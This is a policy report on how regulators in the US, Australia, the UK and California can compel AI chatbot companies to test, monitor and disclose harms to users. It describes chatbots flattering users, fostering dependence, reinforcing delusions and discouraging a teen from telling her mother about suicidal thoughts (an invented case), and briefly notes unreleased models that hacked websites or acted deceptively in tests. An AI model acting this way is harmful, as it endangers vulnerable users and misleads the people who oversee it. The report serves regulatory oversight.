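# How regulators can require AI developers to test and monitor user harms before and after release

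## What user harms are and why regulators want evidence of them

An AI chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next words. People use chatbots for homework, office work and code, and some use them for company or for advice when they are unhappy. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 14% use them for companionship or emotional support, according to survey figures in JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature. Among teenagers, 64% use them. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), published by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

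User harm is damage to a person from their own use of an AI system. The term excludes harm to third parties, such as victims of fraud committed with a chatbot's help. This report mainly covers psychological and social damage.

Regulators took up user harms after a series of deaths and breakdowns, including the suicides of two teenagers, Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer III, whose parents sued OpenAI and Character.AI respectively. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain "what steps, if any," they had taken to evaluate the safety of their chatbots as companions. Sixteen US states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, and most chatbot bills required companies to report. The reason, according to JCOTS, is that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing, risk assessment and incident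 reporting.

A regulator who wants to fill that gap needs to know what the law can compel a company to hand over, what anyone can measure, and how far company practice falls short of the current rules.

### The harms at issue

Five harms recur in the bills, the lawsuits and the research:

- Encouragement of self-harm: the chatbot's replies support a user's thoughts of suicide or self-injury, or help the user act on them.
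- Reinforcement of delusions: the replies affirm a false belief that the user holds fast against all evidence, and so help to cut the user off from shared reality.
- Emotional reliance: the user becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, duties or well-being.
- Isolation: conversations with the chatbot take the place of human contact, and the user's social circle shrinks.
- Sexual or manipulative talk with minors: the chatbot engages a child in sexual or romantic exchanges, or uses guilt, flattery or secrecy to keep the child talking or spending.

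JCOTS's longer list also includes abusive behavior by chatbots and encouragement of violence against other people. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests, contributes to several of these harms. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for California lawmakers, traces sycophancy to training on human feedback, during which the model learns to agree because people reward agreement.

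These harms occur across different types of product. California law defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. Replika and Character.AI fit that description by design, but the definition can also cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT. JCOTS cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that only 5% of people who turn to AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship, so a rule that covered only specialist apps would miss most of this use.

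### Model behavior, exposure and outcome

The five harms include both things a chatbot does, such as encouraging self-harm, and things that happen to a person, such as isolation. Even excellent evidence about one kind can leave the other unknown, so it helps to measure model behavior, exposure and outcome separately. Model behavior is what the chatbot writes. Exposure is how many users encounter that behavior, and how often. Outcome is what happens to those users afterwards.

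Lena, an invented 16-year-old user, opens a general-purpose chatbot for help with chemistry. Late one night in the second week, she mentions that her friends have left her out of a trip, and the chatbot responds warmly. By the third week she writes every night, and the chatbot sometimes tells her that it understands her better than her friends do and would miss her if she stopped coming. In the fourth week she writes that everyone would be better off without her. The chatbot gives her the number of a crisis line but adds that she doesn't need to worry her mother with this, and two days later her messages stop.

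Anyone who has the log can measure the behavior. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built automatic detectors for eight kinds of risky reply. Two of them fit Lena's third week: a chatbot presenting itself as better than human relationships, and a chatbot giving its own emotional needs as a reason for the user to stay. The reply in the fourth week is harder to score, because a test that checks only for a crisis line would pass it despite the remark about the mother. Scoring single replies can also exaggerate the risk, since one affectionate sentence may be harmless. Akpinar and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a conversation in which flagged replies accumulate with an otherwise benign one that contains a single flag. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) likewise criticizes many benchmarks, the fixed sets of test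 prompts that researchers use to compare models, for scoring replies one at a time and so missing repeated encouragement of dependence.

Lena's log can't be used to measure exposure, meaning how many users received such replies. She may be one of forty teenagers who got them that month or one of forty thousand, and finding out would require a count across all conversations. Test results can't replace that count. Akpinar and colleagues wrote prompts to provoke the eight behaviors, and 2.7% of the labels in the resulting collection were positive, but they warn that the collection can't be used to estimate how common the behaviors are in natural conversation. Company statistics may also measure something else. OpenAI's published prevalence figures, for example, estimate how many users show signs of distress or attachment, not how many received a bad reply.

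The log also doesn't show what happened to Lena afterwards. She may have told her mother after all and be feeling better, she may have moved to another app, or she may be in hospital, and the log would be the same in each case. Akpinar and colleagues gave up on reading harm from chat data and measured risk instead, because the outcome depends on the user's circumstances, which a chatbot's operating data do not contain. A hospital record would show an injury but very likely no mention of a chatbot.

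California's new child-safety statute, Adam's Law, addresses both outcomes and chatbot behaviors. Its text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a legislation tracker page, defines a "covered harm" as an outcome, such as severe and foreseeable psychological harm that a child's use of the chatbot causes. But many of the things an operator must take reasonable measures to prevent are behaviors, such as simulating romantic interest in a child, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, or discouraging the child from taking a safety concern to an appropriate adult. The last of these would cover the remark about Lena's mother. Regulating behavior makes sense because companies control it, but an operator could follow all of these rules without anyone learning whether children are better off.

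### Who holds which information

The developer trains the model, and the operator offers a product built on it to the public. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. A small firm that builds a companion app on somebody else's model is only an operator. The developer has the training records and the results of tests on the model. The operator has the chat logs, the account details, the hours of use, and the instructions and filters it has added to the model.

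That wrapping can change test results, so a developer's test of the bare model is weak evidence about an operator's app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families by sending each the same prompts through the interface that developers provide for other programs (the API) and through the chatbot that the public uses. Scores from one did not reliably predict scores from the other. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) also treats the model and its interface as a pair, and warns policymakers against relying on tests that do not reflect how people use chatbots.

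The user and the people around her have other evidence. Lena has her conversations and knows how she feels, though she may not notice gradual changes from week to week. Her mother sees that she has stopped going out. A psychiatrist could take a history and make a diagnosis, usually without seeing any of the messages. A case from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026) shows what a medical history and chat logs each contribute. After several sleepless days and heavy chatbot use, a young woman came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. Her doctors established that she had no history of psychosis, had been short of sleep, and had been taking prescribed stimulants. Only the chat logs showed that ChatGPT, after first warning her that a full download of her brother's consciousness was impossible, had told her that "digital resurrection tools"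 were "emerging in real life".

The regulator starts with none of this information. Companies guard their data, so a government must gather its own slowly and indirectly, a position JCOTS calls "information asymmetry." Developers do have logs of users' chats. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the privacy policies of six leading developers and found that all six appear to train their models on users' chats by default and some keep the chats indefinitely.

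Outside researchers have to get chat logs from users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people, obtained through a public survey and the Human Line Project, a support organization for people who report emotional harm from AI. All the logs came from users or relatives who reported harm, so the study can describe these conversations but cannot compare them with those of people who talked just as long without harm. An operator could at least begin that comparison with the logs on its own servers. Operators' private control of the logs is therefore the regulator's main problem, because a regulator can commission its own tests and surveys but cannot recreate millions of real conversations.

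Giving the state all chatbot logs would be a poor remedy, because people confide health fears and legal troubles to chatbots. These conversations have no legal privilege, according to IAPP's *The Battle Over Your Chatbot Logs* (2026), a session at a privacy professionals' conference. *Jen King's Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (King, 2025) made the narrower request that developers track and report figures on privacy, safety and users' experiences of harm, and give vetted researchers more access to chatbot training data.

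### What changes at release

Before release, a company controls the test conditions. It can run the same conversation a thousand times, change one instruction, and compare the new model with the old one. It can also use a simulated user (a second language model that plays, say, a distressed teenager) so that no real person is at risk. But it cannot observe how the model affects real people, such as whether they lose sleep or drift away from friends.

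Monitoring after release can show how a product affects real users, but evaluators no longer control how people use it. Users decide how much to talk and about what, and developers keep changing the product, so a finding about a chatbot in 2022 may not hold for the same chatbot in 2024, as JCOTS notes. Monitoring also detects harms only after they have begun. Still, some problems become apparent only after release. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it in April 2025.

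Akpinar and colleagues describe testing before release as comparatively well studied and measurement after release, which is harder, as less developed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of both psychological damage and therapeutic benefit to users, but describes that evidence as limited by small samples and a lack of long-term studies.

### Cause, correlation and baseline rate

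Even if a regulator obtained Lena's log and a medical record showing a suicide attempt, it would not know whether the chatbot caused the attempt. Two things are correlated when they occur together more often than chance would produce, but one causes the other when removing it would have prevented the outcome or made it less likely. Correlation is poor evidence of causation with chatbots because distressed people also seek them out.

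*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found that daily AI users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Heavy use may lower people's mood, low mood may lead people to use chatbots more, or something else, such as losing a job, may cause both. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at UCSF, describes three possible links between heavy chatbot use and psychosis. Heavy use may be a symptom, as frequent showering is for one of his patients when becoming manic. It may trigger an illness in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may hasten or worsen an illness that was coming anyway.

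Following the same people over time helps somewhat in separating cause from effect. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. Chatbot use did not predict changes on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Similarly, the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Even when chatbot use comes before loneliness, it may not be the cause, since a breakup could lead first to late-night chats and then to deeper loneliness.

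The baseline rate is how often an outcome occurs anyway, among comparable people who do not use the product. It matters here because more than a billion people use chatbots every week, according to IAPP. If one person in 5,000 developed psychosis for the first time each year (an illustrative figure), 200,000 chatbot users would fall ill annually even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have alarming chat logs. If chatbots raised the risk by a tenth, there would be 20,000 additional cases, but nobody could identify them by reading case histories. Detecting the increase would require comparing rates, either between users and similar non-users or between people who encountered a certain chatbot behavior often and people who encountered it rarely. The second comparison needs exposure data, which the operator holds.

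The review *Characterizing the spiral* concludes that no reported case has yet established that AI use caused a delusion. JCOTS accepts that population-level proof is missing but recommends legislation anyway because of the extreme harms to some users. Prinstein (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of the American Psychological Association that existing research on child development is enough to act on. Restrictions also have drawbacks. Small, short studies have found less loneliness and depression among some chatbot users, and Akpinar and colleagues caution that suppressing harmful content outright can push users towards less restrictive platforms.

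Some rules probably need more proof than others. Lawmakers don't need epidemiological evidence to ban chatbots from talking children out of confiding in a parent, because the behavior is objectionable in itself and nothing is lost by banning it. Adam's Law also sets a default limit of two hours of chatting a day for children, and only a comparison of children with and without the limit could show whether it makes them less lonely.

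## Documents and data that regulators obtain by order

Companies already hold much of the evidence that regulators lack, including test results, complaint logs, hours of use by age, and messages in which employees argued about a feature. Regulators can obtain it directly with a legally binding order. An order produces only what the company has recorded, so its value depends heavily on how much the company chose to measure.

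### The FTC's study of companion chatbots

Section 6(b) of the US Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC require a company to answer specific questions in writing about its business, conduct and practices. The agency does not need to suspect the company of anything. According to an FTC (2025) memo on its powers, the agency can use 6(b) orders for broad studies that have no law enforcement purpose. The recipient can ask the commission to narrow or cancel the order. If the company fails to comply, the FTC can send a notice of default and go to court. After a 30-day grace period, the company owes a penalty for each further day.

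In September 2025 the FTC's commissioners voted 3-0 to send such orders to seven companies. The FTC's announcement lists them as Alphabet (Google's parent), Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. Only Character Technologies specializes in companion products. The FTC could include the others because it defined a companion product broadly, as a program that uses generative AI to simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment. Anthropic, Microsoft and Replika's maker received no orders. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the agency had picked the firms "very selectively" so that the study would not last forever.

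The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) contains 23 numbered items, most covering the period since January 2022. Each company had 45 days from receiving the order to reply, and a company official had to swear to the answers. Within the first 14 days, the company also had to tell FTC staff which questions it could not answer because someone else held the information, and name the holder. This helps when an operator builds on another firm's model, because the FTC learns where to send its next order.

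On testing before release, the FTC asked how each company had trained, audited and red-teamed its product (red-teaming means attacking a product on purpose to find its weak points), and whether it had done so differently for different ages. For every assessment of possible harm, the company had to give:

- the version of the product and the harms it looked for
- the main metrics, and the thresholds it used to judge whether the version met its standards
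- the safeguards it considered or tested, and its reasons for rejecting any of them
- the job title of whoever approved the release.

The reasons for rejecting safeguards may be the most useful of these. Suppose the operator of Lena's chatbot had tested a version that never claimed to miss her, then dropped it because teenagers chatted less. The operator would be unlikely to mention this in a published safety document, but would have to include the test, the decision and the reason in a complete answer to the FTC.

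Companies had to explain how they detect harm after release, whether through classifiers (programs that label conversations), human reviewers or complaints, and what qualifications the people doing this work have. They also had to report the results of any tests of safeguards since release. A separate item covers research into links between the product and harm, or between the product and the time people spend on it, including A/B tests, in which a company gives two groups of users different versions and compares what they do. The FTC also demanded documents about concerns that employees had raised, and it defines documents to include drafts, Slack chats and work messages on employees' own phones.

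#### Monthly figures by age group

The most novel part of the order is probably its statistics. Companies had to report several of them month by month and separately for children under 13, teenagers from 13 to 17, young adults from 18 to 24, and everyone aged 25 or over:

| Subject | What the FTC asked for each month |
| --- | --- |
| Use | Daily and monthly active users; chat sessions per user, minutes per session, and minutes per day and per month |
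| Money | Revenue from each product, by source |
| Complaints | Number of complaints about the chatbot's replies, by topic |

The FTC asked for the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles of sessions and minutes. The upper percentiles matter because the harms at issue may be concentrated among heavy users, whose usage can't be seen in an average. For example, if the median teenager chatted for ten minutes a day and the 95th percentile were three hours (invented figures), one teenager in twenty would be chatting for three hours or more. The FTC could also use the revenue figures to see how much money each age group brings in.

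The FTC ordered companies to list each reply they had "associated with" a negative impact, with its date, the user's age group and what the company did about it. The FTC did not ask for a monthly count of safety incidents. It could compute one from the list, but the total would include only what the company had noticed. The remark about not worrying Lena's mother would be on the list only if a classifier, a reviewer or a complaint had flagged it. A company with good detectors could therefore report more harmful replies than a careless competitor whose chatbot produces more of them. Sexual content is a partial exception, because the FTC asked directly for statistics on how common sexually themed replies are in each age group.

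The FTC's figures will also put a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old in the same age group, even though the resolution that authorized the study named "children and the elderly" as examples of vulnerable consumers. Scott and Gillibrand (2026), two US senators, wrote to the FTC about chatbots that February and cited research on how ageing affects thinking. The FTC can't use the monthly figures to study older users separately unless it asks companies to divide the oldest group further.

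#### The report is still to come

As of early December 2026, the FTC had published no findings from the study. In June, nine months after the orders went out, Ferguson told MLex that companies were cooperating, that data was "already arriving", and that he expected to release the report "sometime next year", meaning 2027. That timing suggests the 45-day deadline was flexible in practice. In the order, the FTC also invites companies to discuss narrowing the questions with its staff.

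Ferguson says a 6(b) study usually takes about five years, so a 2027 report would still be quick. He wants to avoid describing an industry that has changed since the study began. I expect parts of the report to be out of date anyway, because developers replace their models so often. The figures on use and money should stay relevant longer than descriptions of tests on models that are no longer available.

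### Study orders and investigative demands

The FTC investigates possible violations of consumer protection law using civil investigative demands, which news reports often call subpoenas. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the agency can issue one if it has "reason to believe" that someone holds information relevant to unfair or deceptive practices. A demand therefore does not establish that the recipient broke the law, or even that the recipient is a suspect.

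Both 6(b) orders and investigative demands can compel written answers, and a company can challenge either before the FTC. An investigative demand can also compel people to testify. The two differ mainly in how the FTC uses the evidence. A 6(b) study normally leads to a report on an industry, while an investigation may lead to a case against a company.

The FTC is now using both on OpenAI. In the summer of 2026 it opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, and it confirmed the investigation on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). On October 14 it sent investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to an unnamed source in Curi's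 Axios report, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Less than two weeks later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

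These demands followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or acted deceptively in tests. That is a different problem from a chatbot that isolates a teenager, and the demands are not the enforcement stage of the 2025 chatbot study, which did not include Anthropic.

The documents could still bear on user harm because the FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. An investigator can compare a company's advertisements with its internal safety records. If a company told parents that its chatbot was safe for teenagers while its own tests showed otherwise, the FTC would not need to prove that the chatbot had made anyone ill to show deception. An unfairness case is harder because the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury,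 and that benefits don't outweigh it.

The 6(b) answers could also support such a case. Ferguson told MLex that the answers would help the agency judge whether companies' claims about their products are false, but that he wanted to understand the market before suing anyone.

### Australia's notices to four companion apps

Australia is the best example so far of what such orders produce, because its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has published the answers. On October 16, 2025, eSafety sent legal notices to the companies behind four companion apps: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. A company that failed to reply properly risked penalties of up to A$825,000 a day, according to eSafety. The notices were issued under section 56(2) of the Online Safety Act 2021, which lets the regulator demand a one-off report on how a service meets the government's safety expectations.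 Another provision lets it require reports at regular intervals, according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*.

eSafety asked how the companies had protected children between July and September 2025. Its questions covered age checks, safety staff, red-teaming, training data, and the tools that check what users write and what the chatbot replies. The summary came out in March 2026, about five months after the notices, and it names each company.

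The answers in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (2026) show large differences between firms:

| Company | Staff responsible for safety | Checks users' messages for self-harm | Confirmed user reports about self-harm, July to September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character.AI | 37 | On all models | 642 |
| Chai | 6.5 | On some models | 28 |
| Nomi | None dedicated (7 staff in total) | On half of its models | 2 |
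| Chub AI | None dedicated | On no models | No figure |

Some of these facts are enough to show serious failings without further research. Chub AI had no tools to catch harmful replies and relied on choosing models it believed were less likely to produce adult content. None of the four had robust age checks, so children could reach features meant for adults.

The last column is much weaker evidence. It counts reports that each company confirmed as breaches of its own terms of service, and Chub AI's terms did not specifically mention self-harm. Character.AI's high number may reflect more users, better reporting tools or stricter rules as well as worse conversations, so the table does not show that Nomi was three hundred times safer.

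Percentages of models can also mislead. The unchecked half of Nomi's models included its proprietary model, and if most conversations ran on that model, far more than half of the messages went unchecked. eSafety's summary also gives two incompatible figures for the share of Nomi's models that lacked a check for self-harm in replies, 17% in one place and 83% in another.

The answers about error rates may be the most informative. eSafety asked how often each company's safety tools made mistakes. Chub AI had no figures. Nomi used to record figures for some of its tools but had stopped. Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI replied that its methods did not produce an error rate, though it did measure precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the tool flags). So eSafety could publish where the companies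 had installed filters, but its summary does not assess whether the filters worked.

eSafety also did not check the answers by testing the apps. Its key findings list Chai among the services that did not direct users to help after detecting self-harm in their messages. But in the same summary, Chai states that a special model answered such messages with "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as a change made during or after the three months in question. Sending Chai a few dozen test messages at the time would have shown whether it directed users to help.

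eSafety also could not learn from the notices how many children were exposed to harmful replies, so it used a survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17. Among those who had used an AI assistant or companion, 3% said it had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body.

After the notices, two of the companies restricted access in Australia. Character.AI closed its chat service to users under 18, and Chai stopped offering free access. Chub AI had blocked Australian users on October 1, 2025, about two weeks before the notices. It's hard to know how much the notices influenced Character.AI and Chai. Chai dated its change to March 8, 2026, one day before most of Australia's new codes on age-restricted material took effect. Companies that breach those codes can be fined up to A$49.5 million.

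### Ofcom's power to make companies produce new information

Section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, demand any information it needs for its online safety work, including information that a company must first "obtain or generate". Ofcom can also require a company to run a test or demonstration while Ofcom staff watch remotely. So in principle, it could have told Nomi to measure its filters' error rates instead of accepting that nobody recorded them.

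The Act lets Ofcom demand information about how a child used a service when a coroner is investigating the child's death. If Lena had died in Britain, the coroner might have received her conversations this way even if her family could not open her account.

A company that ignores a demand faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and a senior manager it has named as responsible can be prosecuted.

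These powers may not cover every chatbot. Parliament wrote the 2023 Act mainly for social networks, search engines and pornography sites. In a November 2024 open letter, Ofcom explained that the Act applies to a chatbot service if, for example, users can share their chatbots or the resulting content with each other, or if the tool searches several websites. Character.AI clearly qualifies because users publish characters for others. An app in which one person talks privately to one companion may not, although it could pose the same risk of emotional reliance.

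### The attorneys general's letter of December 2025

US states have also taken a softer approach than legislation. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of states and territories, wrote with concerns about sycophantic and delusional replies to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Character Technologies and Replika. They wanted companies to test models for these replies before release, and to let outside auditors examine the models and publish findings without the company's approval. They also wanted companies to have procedures for logging incidents of psychological harm and notifying affected users, somewhat as they do for data breaches.

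The attorneys general asked the companies by letter to commit to these measures by January 16, 2026, but the letter did not legally require them to respond. The attorneys general also had no duty to publish any answers. A company that accepted every measure would have been promising to produce evidence later, whereas eSafety's notices required facts about a fixed period.

If a letter fails, an attorney general can sue or use state consumer law to issue investigative demands much like the FTC's. Texas had already sent such demands to Meta and Character.AI in August 2025. Curi reported that a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. In a lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant documents through a process called discovery.

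The letter may still have some legal use, because a company that received it can hardly claim later that nobody had warned it about delusional replies.

### Knowledge, ignorance and secrecy

Company records are the best available evidence of what a company knew and when. Outside tests and surveys can show that a chatbot encourages reliance, but not that its operator had measured the problem before release. Internal records are also hard to improve later, because an order that covers drafts and staff messages can reveal where the official account differs from what employees wrote at the time.

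Records are much poorer evidence that a product is safe. A company that reports no cases of emotional reliance may have looked carefully and found none, or it may never have looked. The FTC partly anticipated this by requiring companies to explain any incomplete answers and by asking for their monitoring methods as well as their results. If a company admitted that it had no method for detecting reliance, that would itself be a useful finding.

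Regulators can order a company to calculate figures from data it already holds. Some firms may never have worked out how long their heaviest teenage users chat, but they can do so from existing logs, and the FTC's request for percentiles effectively makes them do it. Information that a company never had is harder to obtain. The operator never had a record of what happened to Lena, for example. Even if Ofcom used its power to make a company generate such information, someone would have to follow up users or link their accounts to health records, which would raise privacy problems.

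Orders for existing records also give companies a reason not to study harm, because regulators and plaintiffs can use the resulting documents against them. Regulators can weaken this incentive by requiring all companies to measure the same things, which is part of the reasoning behind compulsory risk assessments such as those in California's Adam's Law.

Confidentiality limits how much of the evidence anyone else can use. The FTC promised to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so a parent who reads the eventual report may learn that one company found a problem among teenagers without learning which company. The FTC also promised to give a company ten days' notice before disclosing most material marked confidential. It can publish parts of what it collects when that serves the public interest, and share confidential material with other enforcement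 agencies that agree to protect it.

With only seven recipients, keeping companies anonymous is difficult. Character Technologies is the only companion specialist among them, so a figure for "specialist apps" would identify it. The FTC may have to merge categories or leave out informative numbers. eSafety made a milder compromise by naming companies but withholding some sensitive details and converting counts of models into percentages.

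There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A precise description of a self-harm filter could help people get around it. Complaint files describe painful moments in people's lives, so the FTC asked for complaints with identifying details removed. But outside researchers can't check the agency's analysis or reuse the data, so a state legislature that wants to know whether teenagers' use of a particular chatbot rises after a design change would probably have to obtain the figures itself.

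## Risk assessments and independent audits: California's Adam's Law

Ordering a company to hand over its existing records yields nothing about tests it never ran. California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, requires companies to assess a chatbot's risks to children before releasing it, and later to hire an outside auditor to check whether they complied. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, one of the bill's authors.

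Assessments begin on July 1, 2027, and the first audits are due by 2029. For now, the text of the act is the only evidence of what regulators will be able to learn from them.

### Which operators must comply

The act uses California's broad definition of a companion chatbot, so it can cover general assistants as well as specialist apps. But most of its duties apply only to operators that admit users under 18. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a law firm's summary, explains that every operator must either determine each user's age or give all users the protections meant for children. An operator that keeps children out only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

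*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the other duties because it does not allow users under 18. Character.AI has also announced a ban on under-18s. If its age checks work, it may never have to give California a risk assessment, even though it was the subject of some of the earliest lawsuits involving teenagers. Exempting adult-only apps makes sense in a law about children, but a lonely 19-year-old could still use the same app when no one has assessed its risks.

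### The four covered harms

The act, as published by CalMatters (2026), defines a covered harm as any of the following, if a child's use of a companion chatbot causes it:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child
- a highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights that state or federal law protects
- adverse discrimination that violates state or federal law.

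Suicide and self-injury are physical harms. Delusions, emotional reliance and isolation are psychological harms, which Adam's Law defines more narrowly. A psychological harm must be severe, and a "reasonable child" must be liable to suffer it. A teenager's gradual withdrawal from friends may not be severe enough. CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, complained that auditors and courts would have to guess how a hypothetical child of a given age and stage of development would react.

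The reasonable-child test may also exclude some of the children most at risk. A teenager who is prone to psychosis could react to a chatbot's flattery in ways most teenagers would not. The test does not apply to physical harm, so the risk of suicide in a vulnerable child still counts.

All four harms are outcomes for children, so before release operators will have to test what the chatbot writes and infer what might happen to children who use it. The act doesn't explain how to make that inference, so for psychological harm an operator will probably report something like the share of test conversations in which the chatbot encouraged dependence.

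### The assessment due before release

From July 1, 2027, an operator must perform and document a "comprehensive risk assessment" before it offers Californians a new or substantially modified chatbot. A substantial modification is a new version, new release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance."

Giving a chatbot a memory of earlier conversations would clearly meet the definition. A change of tone is harder to classify, because a company could argue that an update like the one that made OpenAI's GPT-4o more flattering changes neither functionality nor performance. The definition does not mention safety, and the operator is the first to judge whether an update meets it.

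Chatbots already on the market in July 2027 need no assessment until their next substantial modification. A late draft would have required one by that date. The difference matters little for the largest companies, which release new versions every few months, but a small companion app that rarely changes could go unassessed for years.

Each assessment must contain:

- a summary of the results of any evaluation of each covered harm
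- a high-level description of the method
- citations to the public benchmarks and research that the operator consulted in developing its evaluations
- a description of any evaluations that did not rely on public benchmarks, or a justification if the operator used nothing else
- a description of any child safety organization, expert or researcher that the operator consulted on new methods.

The required justification is a good idea because a public benchmark may test a bare model one reply at a time, while children use a finished product over weeks. But the act sets no standard for an adequate justification, and a firm with seven employees might write that it could not afford anything else. The act also doesn't require operators to consult experts, only to describe any they did consult.

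The phrase "any evaluation" may cause disputes. An operator that never tested for discrimination could argue that it had no results to summarize. A prosecutor could reply that an assessment with no results for one of four harms is not comprehensive.

The act sets no passing score for a risk assessment. If a chatbot discourages children from confiding in an adult in 3 of every 100 test conversations, the operator must take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risk and document them. The operator may then release a version that still does so in 1 of every 100. One late draft included a duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor, but lawmakers removed it before the final vote. A numerical limit would have been hard to justify, because nobody yet knows how much harm a given rate of bad replies causes. Without any limit, though, a completed assessment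 shows parents that a company looked for risks but doesn't prove that the chatbot is safe.

Most parents will never see the risk assessment, because the operator doesn't have to publish it or file it with the state. The operator must publish a child safety policy, but the policy only has to describe in general terms how the chatbot prevents covered harms and how the operator complies with the other rules. The operator can keep test results private until an auditor or a prosecutor asks for them.

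Only one provision of the act explicitly requires tests with real children. By January 1, 2028, and every two years after, an operator must test its interface with representative samples of children and parents to check that they can find and use the safety features. These tests could show whether Lena's mother would find the time-limit setting, but not whether a time limit would make Lena less lonely.

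### Two versions of the audit section

Lawmakers wrote two versions of the audit section because a separate bill on AI auditors, AB 1405, was still pending. One version applies if AB 1405 takes effect by January 1, 2027, and the other applies if it does not. Newsom signed AB 1405 on September 9, one day before Adam's Law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives no special effective date, and ordinary California statutes signed in September take effect the following January 1. AB 1405 should therefore just meet the deadline, so the version written to work alongside it should apply.

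Most of the rules are the same in both versions. An operator must have its first audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first makes a companion chatbot public, whichever is later. After that, it must have an audit every two years and before it releases any substantial modification whose risk assessment "shows an increased child safety risk." One audit can cover several comparable chatbots. Until 2032, an operator is exempt if its gross revenue in the previous calendar year was below $500 million.

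That exemption covers many of the companies with the weakest safeguards. A firm the size of Nomi, which has seven employees, is very unlikely to have $500 million in revenue. Small operators must still do risk assessments, but they don't need independent audits until 2032.

#### What the auditor examines

A child safety audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, and systems" that an operator needs to comply with the act. The auditor's report must describe the operator's policies, its measures against covered harms, the tests it ran to see whether those measures work, and any material departures from the law. It must also assess whether the operator has given senior staff real authority over these controls.

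The act doesn't require auditors to talk to the chatbot. It grants them access to all "documentation" reasonably necessary for the audit, but doesn't mention the model or users' conversations. Operators may also forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on company premises. Such an audit can establish that a company ran the tests it described and followed its own crisis protocol. A careful auditor might notice if the tests were too easy, but has no duty to run harder ones.

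#### Who may be an auditor

AB 1405 sets the rules for auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who audits AI controls for compliance with California law must be on a public state registry. Registered auditors can't review their own work or have a financial interest that would impair their independence. They can't assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months, and individual auditors can't seek a job there during the audit. An earlier draft would have banned them from taking a job there for a year afterwards.

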